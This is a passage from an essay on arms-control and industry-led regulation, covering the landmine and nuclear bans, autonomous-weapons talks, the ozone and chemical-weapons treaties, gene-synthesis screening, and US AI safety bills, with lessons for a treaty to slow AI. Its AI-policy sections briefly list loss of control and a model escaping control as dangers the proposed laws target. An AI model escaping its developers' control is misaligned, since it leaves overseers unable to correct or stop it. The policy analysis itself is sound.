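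The casualty figures are harder to interpret. Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to around 3,400 in 2013, and have since roughly doubled. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports nearly 7,000 people killed or injured in 2025, including at least 1,955 deaths. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria. Just over half of the total was therefore in two countries that have not joined the treaty.

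These totals also include unexploded shells and homemade mines. In 2024, homemade mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020. So the totals depend partly on the number of wars. Peace in countries such as Angola and Cambodia, as well as the treaty, probably contributed to the earlier fall.

The ban also influenced some governments that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States made no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and led the world in funding clearance. This is good evidence that a treaty can affect how a country outside it behaves. But the restraint was easy to reverse. President Biden sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed most of the remaining limits by memo in December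 2025.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start making mines. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162 members.

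All five countries border Russia or are close to it. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines throughout its invasion of Ukraine. The five governments decided that it was no longer safe to give up a weapon their most likely enemy was using. Mark Hiznay, a Landmine Monitor editor, replied that if they use mines, clearing the land and helping the new victims could take decades.

The treaty does not let a country at war withdraw, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members declared in December that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they imposed no penalty. They also expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

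Five of the treaty's 166 members have left. They were countries for which giving up landmines was a real sacrifice, and they left when the ban began to limit how they could defend themselves. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, whereas Tonga sacrifices nothing by giving up landmines.

### The nuclear weapons ban

Campaigners used the same method against nuclear weapons. Doctors from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) helped found the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and harvests. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at the conferences.

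The usual forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus and had not produced a treaty since the 1990s, so supporters moved to the UN General Assembly. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the ban, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The Dutch government had joined the talks largely because its parliament insisted, after a citizens' petition. No other NATO member and none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part.

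The treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it. By September 2026 it had 75 members, and 25 more states had signed but not ratified it, according to Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*. The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then gave them up, chaired the conference. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, addressed the delegates for IPPNW (2026).

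The conference's declaration attacked the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but did not agree on how to fund it in the longer term.

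The treaty's supporters did not expect Russia or the United States to sign soon. They hope the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, so that banks become reluctant to finance the manufacturers, engineers to work for them, and allied governments to host the weapons. Governments condemned chemical weapons for decades before most destroyed their stocks, so slow early progress does not prove the theory wrong.

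The United States, Britain and France replied in 2017 that they would never join the nuclear ban treaty. They argued that it could not eliminate a single weapon because it ignored the security fears that lead countries to keep nuclear arms. Critics add that shame works mostly on democracies. A Dutch pension fund has to answer to its members and the press, but no campaign can put similar pressure on North Korea over its arsenal. The treaty also leaves most details of how to verify disarmament to be settled when a nuclear-armed state wants to join.

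Divestment gives some support to each side. The year after the treaty, the pension fund ABP decided to drop nuclear-weapons makers, citing changes in society, including internationally. In early 2024, campaigners who track this money reported that 287 financial institutions backed such companies, and a year later they reported 260. But the value of the shares and bonds those institutions held in the companies rose from about $480 billion to more than $510 billion. Norway's oil fund had excluded several of the companies more than ten years before the treaty, so not every such decision resulted from it.

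There is also little sign that the treaty has affected nuclear arsenals. China's has more than doubled since 2017, and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising theirs. A few years is a short test of a theory that expects change over generations. But supporters can always ask for more time, and a campaign about a fast-moving technology may not have it.

### Pressure from inside: the nuclear freeze

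An earlier movement first addressed its demands to a government that owned the weapons. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. The proposal was short enough to fit on a ballot paper. It also met the objection that only one side would disarm, because neither country had to stop unless the other did.

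More than 150 Vermont towns endorsed the nuclear freeze at their meetings in March 1982. In June, up to a million people demonstrated in New York for the freeze and for disarmament. That autumn, ten states held statewide votes on the freeze. Nine approved it, and it won about 60 per cent of the votes overall.

Congress was more divided. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed a weaker one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution did not bind the president, and the Senate voted 58 to 40 that October to set the idea aside. In 1984 President Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever adopted one.

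Reagan came to office scornful of arms control, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to this change in policy.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives public pressure much of the credit. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, argues that it brought the Reagan administration to the negotiating table sooner. But Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since long before the freeze campaign. Beth Fischer puts the turning point in late 1983, when a series of crises convinced Reagan that war could start by accident. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

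The freeze movement probably helped to start negotiations and made some new weapons harder to fund. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in the same month as the New York demonstration, and members of Congress later made their votes for a new missile conditional on his flexibility in those talks. The movement is much less likely to have produced the treaty, which came four years after the movement was strongest, in 1982 and 1983, and required a Soviet leader willing to sign.

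No comparable movement could operate in Moscow, where the police harassed and arrested members of a small independent peace group formed in 1982. Reagan also responded to frightened voters by promising a defence against missiles in March 1983, which let him agree that the danger was intolerable while continuing to build weapons.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each one. Human Rights Watch and other groups, several of them veterans of the landmine campaign, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons the next year in the CCW, the forum that the landmine campaign had abandoned.

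By late 2026 most governments wanted to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation, leading to a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the CCW committee proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

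The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva in November but could agree to neither. Their talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). They gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to develop "an international instrument", with work to take place in 2027 and 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told the news agency AFP that members settled on the word "elaborate" because some counthad objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

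They also put off deciding whether the text will be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is the campaign's own, and according to Jurist it includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

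Thöni called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. After 12 years of discussion, governments now have to write a text, and the United States and Russia will take part. But either country can still block a binding text in 2028, and by then armies will have had two more years to buy the weapons.

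Although the CCW decides by consensus, its members agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. Few armies relied on such lasers, so states gave up little by banning them. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are already in use in Ukraine, and the countries best able to build them are the most reluctant to accept limits.

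The campaign could copy Canada and move negotiations among the supportive states outside the CCW. Those states have a large majority in the General Assembly, and a treaty negotiated there could be much stricter than anything the CCW produces, but it would begin without the United States and Russia. The landmine withdrawals also suggest that some of the European countries that might sign would leave again if they expected Russia to attack them with such weapons.

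### What this means for a treaty to slow AI

PauseAI, Team Human and several other campaigns want a treaty to pause or slow the development of the most capable AI. They face the same choice between strong terms and the participation of the countries that matter most. How the treaty takes effect can influence which of the two they get.

| Agreement | Who could block the text | What brought it into force | Main powers outside |
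|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Any member of the CCW | 20 states | None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Any member of the Conference on Disarmament, until the General Assembly took over | 44 named states, not all of which have ratified | Not in force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified |
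| Landmine ban, 1997 | More than a third of those voting | 40 states | United States, Russia, China and India |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | More than a third of those voting | 50 states | All nine nuclear-armed states |

A landmine treaty does some good even without the main military powers, because every member that destroys its stocks reduces the number of mines. AI is different, since the first dangerous model will probably come from whichever developer is ahead. American companies currently have the most advanced models, and Chinese companies are some months behind.

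Suppose the two companies in the earlier example, which would build a dangerous model in weeks 50 and 58, are American and Chinese, and that no company elsewhere could do so before week 90. A treaty that stopped all work outside the United States and China would not delay the first such model at all. A much weaker treaty that made those two countries take 10 per cent longer would delay it by five weeks. If the United States alone stopped, China would build the model first, so no American government is likely to agree to stop alone.

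So a weak treaty with both countries seems better than a strong one with neither. But the example assumes that the weak treaty slows somebody down, and a text like the one from Geneva would not. Two years of talks about whether to have rules could even help the developers, since governments can point to the talks when campaigners ask for action. A treaty that begins with shared tests would need fixed dates for limits to take effect, as a loose company commitment would.

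A strong treaty could still matter without the leading AI countries if the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines joined. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of their memory. If these suppliers made their exports depend on limits to AI training, they could slow both leading countries without waiting for either to sign. Countries without nuclear weapons have no similar leverage over the nuclear powers.

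This would be hard to organise. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on the United States for their security. Taiwan is also not a UN member, so it would probably have to adopt the terms through its own export rules. Chips already in data centres would keep working. Trying to restrict supply would also give the United States and China a stronger reason to build their own factories.

Negotiators would also have to choose a ratification rule. A ban meant to create shame can take effect once any 40 or 50 countries have ratified it. A treaty to slow AI might instead take effect only when both the United States and China have ratified it, so that neither has to hold back while the other races. That would help with trust, but it would give each country a veto. The nuclear test ban treaty also requires ratification by specific states, and after three decades it has not taken effect because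 some of them have not ratified it.

A treaty limiting AI training would need more careful exit terms than the landmine treaty, which lets a country leave on six months' notice. A country could use those six months to prepare a large training run and start it the day the limits stopped applying. A longer notice period, with inspections and limits still in force, would give the other side time to react, but it would also make countries less willing to sign.

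Somebody still has to persuade the two governments to negotiate. American campaigners can use elections, as the freeze movement did, and they can ask for limits that apply only if China accepts them too. They cannot expect an independent movement in China to make the same demand. Chinese scientists and officials may share their fears, but campaigners in Washington or London have little influence over whether those fears reach the people who decide.

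## Turning industry practice into law

A treaty or statute is easier to pass when the companies it will bind ask for it. Companies ask for such laws more often than their reputation suggests, and their reasons affect how good the law is.

### Why companies ask for rules

A company that already spends money on safety wants its competitors to spend it too. Suppose one DNA supplier spends $10 an order on checking what its customers are buying, while a rival checks nothing and charges $10 less. A law that makes both check removes the rival's price advantage, so the careful supplier keeps its customers and the public is safer. Such a law works like the fine in the racing game that makes restraint the better choice for everyone.

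Companies also ask for one rule to replace several. American carmakers accepted federal limits on exhaust fumes in the 1960s partly because California had begun setting its own and other states were likely to follow.

The third motive is to burden rivals. In 2007 the toymaker Mattel recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. It then supported a law, passed in 2008, that made toymakers pay outside laboratories to test their products. The law allowed exceptions for company laboratories that were sufficiently protected from management's influence. Mattel obtained approval to use its own, while people who made wooden toys at home had to pay outside laboratories. The law also reduced the lead in children's toys, so it served the public as well as Mattel.

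The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists wanted bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same because they sold illegal drink when the bars were shut. A legislator could take the bootleggers' money and justify the law with the Baptists' arguments. Campaigners on existential risk are in the Baptists' position whenever a developer supports their bill. They can accept the help, but they should check which of the bill's clauses they would still want if the developer had nothing to gain.

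### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It then spent a decade arguing that the evidence was too weak. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1981, when further regulation looked unlikely.

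An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs. The settlement gave the agency until 1987 to decide whether to regulate them. Meanwhile, British scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American producers now faced the prospect of strict rules at home that would not apply to their European competitors. In September 1986 their trade group endorsed international limits, and DuPont did the same within days.

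DuPont also had a commercial interest in the limits. Its likely substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless a law restricted the cheaper product. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of the company's sales and earned little profit. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont saw regulation as a way to move its customers to more profitable products. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) rejects the more cynical story that DuPont already had a secret substitute ready. The company had told officials that substitutes would take about five years, if there was a market for them. The two accounts are compatible. DuPont probably changed its position because rules were coming anyway, and it preferred rules that would make its laboratories an advantage.

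The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required richer countries only to halve their CFC production and use by the end of the century. DuPont refused to go further, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Eleven days later a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

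Governments could tighten the treaty as evidence came in because its drafters had planned for revision. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members can then speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds all members without a new round of ratification. Most of the technical experts came from industry, including people from companies that sold CFCs and engineers from the electronics and refrigeration companies that bought them. Buyers had no reason to exaggerate how hard the chemicals were to replace. Some had used CFCs to clean circuit boards and found that they could save money by not cleaning them at all. In 1989 the technical panel reported that users could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000. The following year governments agreed to end production by then, and they later moved the date to 1996 for richer countries.

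Industry experts were less helpful on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, except for critical uses with no workable alternative. American strawberry growers kept getting exemptions until 2016. The farmers who bought the chemical liked it and said they could not manage without it. The experts who knew the most about growing strawberries tended to work with the growers.

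Two further provisions discouraged countries from staying out. The first barred members from buying CFCs from non-members and, after a few years, from selling CFCs to them. The second restricted imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to attract factories would therefore lose most of its customers. South Korea joined in 1992. Taiwan, which could not join, adopted the treaty's limits anyway. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once enough countries had joined, these trade limits made joining better for each remaining country than free riding.

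Trade limits alone would have looked like bullying to countries where most people did not yet own a refrigerator. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to cover the poorer members' additional costs through a fund. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group. Donors have since paid in more than $4 billion.

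Every UN member has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped producing and using about 99 per cent of the chemicals it lists. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it, and scientists used air measurements to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. DuPont's main substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed to phase those down as well.

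### Letting inspectors into chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention depended on foreign inspections of working factories, which DuPont never had to accept. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol goes into both ink and mustard gas, and phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, goes into plastics. A ban that covered only armies would have let a government make weapons in a civilian plant.

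In the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body that ran Responsible Care, decided to help write the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members did not make chemical weapons and did not want to be associated with them, particularly after the Bhopal disaster and Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers. They also expected inspections whether or not they helped, and worried that diplomats with no experience of running a plant would write the procedures. Company experts advised the negotiators in Geneva, and in 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for industry representatives and officials from more than 60 countries.

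Several governments then tested inspections before agreeing to them. In the United States, an Akzo plant in West Virginia took part in a trial in 1989. Companies learned from these trials which records inspectors needed rather than merely wanted, and inspectors learned what they could not find out from a tour. An inspector looking for nerve agent usually doesn't need to know the temperatures, catalysts or customers' names that are often trade secrets.

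The treaty, concluded in 1992, has an annex on confidential information. The inspecting organisation may ask only for what it needs, and its staff sign secrecy agreements. A plant can keep sensitive documents on site, cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, and have samples analysed on the premises. AI developers and their evaluators are now arguing about the same matters, but OpenAI and Anthropic each negotiate their own terms with evaluators, whereas the treaty fixed the rules in advance for every company.

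Thresholds exempt small plants from declaration and inspection. The thresholds are lowest for the most dangerous chemicals, and those for inspection are often higher than those for declaration.

| Chemicals | Companies declare a plant above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol (most of the list) | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
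| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

The limits make sense for detecting a government that wants to arm its soldiers, since an army needs many tonnes, but they give little protection against a small group. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas it had made itself, on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The treaty has a much stricter limit for declaring sarin, 100 grams a year, but a cult making it in secret would not have declared it.

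The treaty also limits trade with non-members. In April 1997 it was about to take effect, and the US Senate had still not approved it. The manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate voted 74 to 26 in favour, five days before the deadline. Trade bodies rarely lobby for inspections of their own members, and some senators would probably not have voted for the treaty without the manufacturers' lobbying.

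By July 2023 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors visit around 240 industrial sites in a normal year, and these inspections of private industry have worked without the leaks that companies feared. The treaty did not stop crimes by governments. Syria used sarin and chlorine after it had joined, and Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018.

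An industry that stays hostile can help block inspections, as the history of the biological weapons treaty suggests. Governments spent six years negotiating inspections for the treaty. American drug companies objected to routine visits because their trade secrets can be living organisms, which an inspector's swab might pick up. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, citing the risk to commercial secrets and doubting that inspections would catch cheats. The talks collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

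### Gene synthesis, where practice has waited for law

Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began checking for dangerous requests. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Under its shared protocol, members compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, keep records for years and report suspicious orders to the authorities. When screening software flags an order, a biologist usually has to decide whether it poses a threat or is for an ordinary experiment.

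The consortium estimates that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That coverage would be very good for a voluntary scheme in most industries, but it is less reassuring here because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. Suppliers outside the consortium also have lower costs. The price of DNA has fallen a great deal while the cost of a biologist's time has not, so checking an order takes up a growing share of its price. A careful supplier pays for these checks, though almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

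Membership does not guarantee that the checks work, either. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers by ordering disguised pieces of an extinct pandemic virus. In 2024 they reported that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them. Some suppliers replied that the buyer was a legitimate laboratory with a biosafety officer. That is a fair point about this order, but it doesn't explain why so few of the companies asked questions.

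AI has also made screening harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or in the DNA industry, published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They had used AI to redesign harmful proteins, without making any, and found that the screening software then in use missed some of the new versions. They told suppliers and software makers privately and worked with them on fixes for months before publishing. The updated software caught most of the designs that seemed likely to work, and the researchers restricted access to the details. The companies deserve credit for cooperating so quickly, but nobody could make a supplier outside the group install the update.

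Governments have moved towards a binding rule on gene-synthesis screening several times. The US has had voluntary guidance since 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers that, from spring 2025, they must buy only from suppliers that screen. This was a clever use of public money because it gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen without regulating them directly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, still listed gene-synthesis screening among the measures governments ought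 to introduce.

The large suppliers have mostly welcomed the idea of a common legal standard, for the same reason as the DNA firm that was losing $10 an order, so industry resistance explains little of the delay. The suppliers have not faced a lawsuit or hostile state law that would be worse for them than a common standard, no disaster has frightened voters, and few politicians gain anything from a rule that most people have never heard of. There is also a technical problem. Laboratories can buy benchtop machines that print short pieces of DNA, and a law aimed only at companies that take orders would not cover those machines.

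### What California and New York took from the developers

Companies' voluntary commitments have become law faster in AI than in gene synthesis. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics what a better law might contain. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is based mostly on what the leading companies were already doing or had promised to do.

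Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework, as companies had promised to do in Seoul. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, like the ones Google had been late with. The law added four measures that no company could have imposed on itself. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die. They must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish certain employees who report dangers.

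The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, lowered the fines and brought the text close to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

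Both laws solve part of the free-rider problem, because a developer can no longer save money by publishing nothing. But they leave the hardest decision with the company, which still chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reason. Neither law lets an official stop a model. The fines are also very small for these companies. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that has just crossed the $500 million line, and 0.002 per cent for one earning $50 billion. In the racing game, a fine that small is far too low to change a decision about a model worth billions, however good the inspectors are.

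### Amodei's proposals of June and November 2026

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported them because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the real ones. He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. He added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, in which case even this would be too little.

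Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. The compute threshold is one tenth of California's, and the spending test would cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue. Covered developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and hire an evaluator who has no financial interest in them and could publish criticism. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue and repeated violations.

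Anthropic was less definite about stopping a dangerous model and offered several options. An agency could fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the agency might have to go through a court, or act only on specific, listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk.

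In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and it was weaker than the framework in several places. A federal court could block a model only if Commerce Department officials persuaded it that a danger was imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The court's halt would last 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but the bill did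 not mention the harm from failing to block it.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that Congress had asked what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft left out things the company would eventually like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulating a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for. That seems right, because an opening offer from the developer most in favour of regulation tends to become the most anyone expects other developers to accept.

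Amodei's November essay went well beyond both texts, listing five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that developers would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei had suggested in September that a law might limit the computing power used to make models more capable. He now prefers to stop models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards, because this rewards a developer for making its model safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train.

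| Text | Outside evaluators | Who could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not required | Nobody | They are state laws |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Required, with no financial stake in the developer | An agency, perhaps through a court | Replaces them only if at least as strong, and only on the same subjects |
| Leaked draft, October | Required, but they certify themselves and the developer may pay them | A federal court, if the danger is imminent | Replaces state rules on frontier AI and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
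| Amodei's principles, November | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company | The government, during training or before release | States may go further in most areas |

The last column, preemption, has caused the most argument. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, and companies usually want it in return for accepting federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's framework, and found preemption spelled out far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors. The FRONTIER Act, the main rival to Anthropic's draft, has a similar clause. An early version by its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's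 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A single federal rule is reasonable if it is strong and officials can update it. Anthropic's October draft was too hard to update. Hashim notes that under it, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Congress would have had to pass another law each time the technology changed. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, can tighten its limits by a vote, and its first version would have done little good without that power.

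### Testing the capture charge

David Sacks and others accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that its competitors cannot afford. When the draft bill leaked, Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner column, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for cheap copies of its own drugs. Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business created these rules and already controls them.

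Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is a low bar by itself. Suppose an AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^25 would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. But the June framework also requires $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and Rijo reports a $500 million revenue test in the October draft too. If a company has to meet both the computing and financial tests, as in the framework, a ten-person start-up is exempt however large its model. A successful start-up may outgrow the exemption, but a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can pay for an evaluator.

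Companies just above the threshold have a better complaint, because the rule would burden them much more than it would burden Anthropic. If evaluations, security and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, that is 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Congress could fix this by paying evaluators from a common fund, to which companies contribute in proportion to revenue. Anthropic's framework mentions pooled funding as an option, which suggests that the company isn't trying to burden its rivals.

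An exempt start-up with little revenue could still train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and according to the framework, dangerous models may need less computing power over time. Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas without being a large chemical company. A law that exempts small firms to avoid accusations of regulatory capture may therefore need a second trigger based on what a model can do, which Anthropic suggests adding later.

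The critics' case is strongest for open models. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot call them back, so it could not obey an order to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic keeps its models on its own computers and sells access to them, so it could follow such an order much more easily. The Washington Examiner column warns that businesses would buy from companies like Anthropic because they had no free alternative. That would benefit Anthropic, but it doesn't make the rule wrong, because the danger from an irreversible release is also real. A fair law would require more thorough testing of open models before release and place no further restrictions on those that pass.

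The texts also differ in what Anthropic would give up. Under the June framework, it would face fines linked to its revenue, have to let outside evaluators publish criticism of it, and lose control over some of its releases. It asked for no protection from lawsuits in return, and Mowshowitz quotes Amodei later insisting that obeying the rules should not shield a company from liability. The November principles would let officials stop Anthropic's training runs and make it wait before using a new model to build the next. A company that wanted only to slow its rivals would be unlikely to propose this, though the leading company does gain something from a common limit on speed, because the companies behind it also have to slow down.

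The October draft looks worse, but the moat theory does not explain it. The draft would have made it hard for the government to block any model, protecting Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic. Hashim more plausibly suggests that the company, having been targeted by a capricious administration, wrote the bill to protect itself from the government. That is also a private interest shaping a public law. The critics who noticed were mostly safety campaigners, who had read the clauses. After they complained for several days, Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

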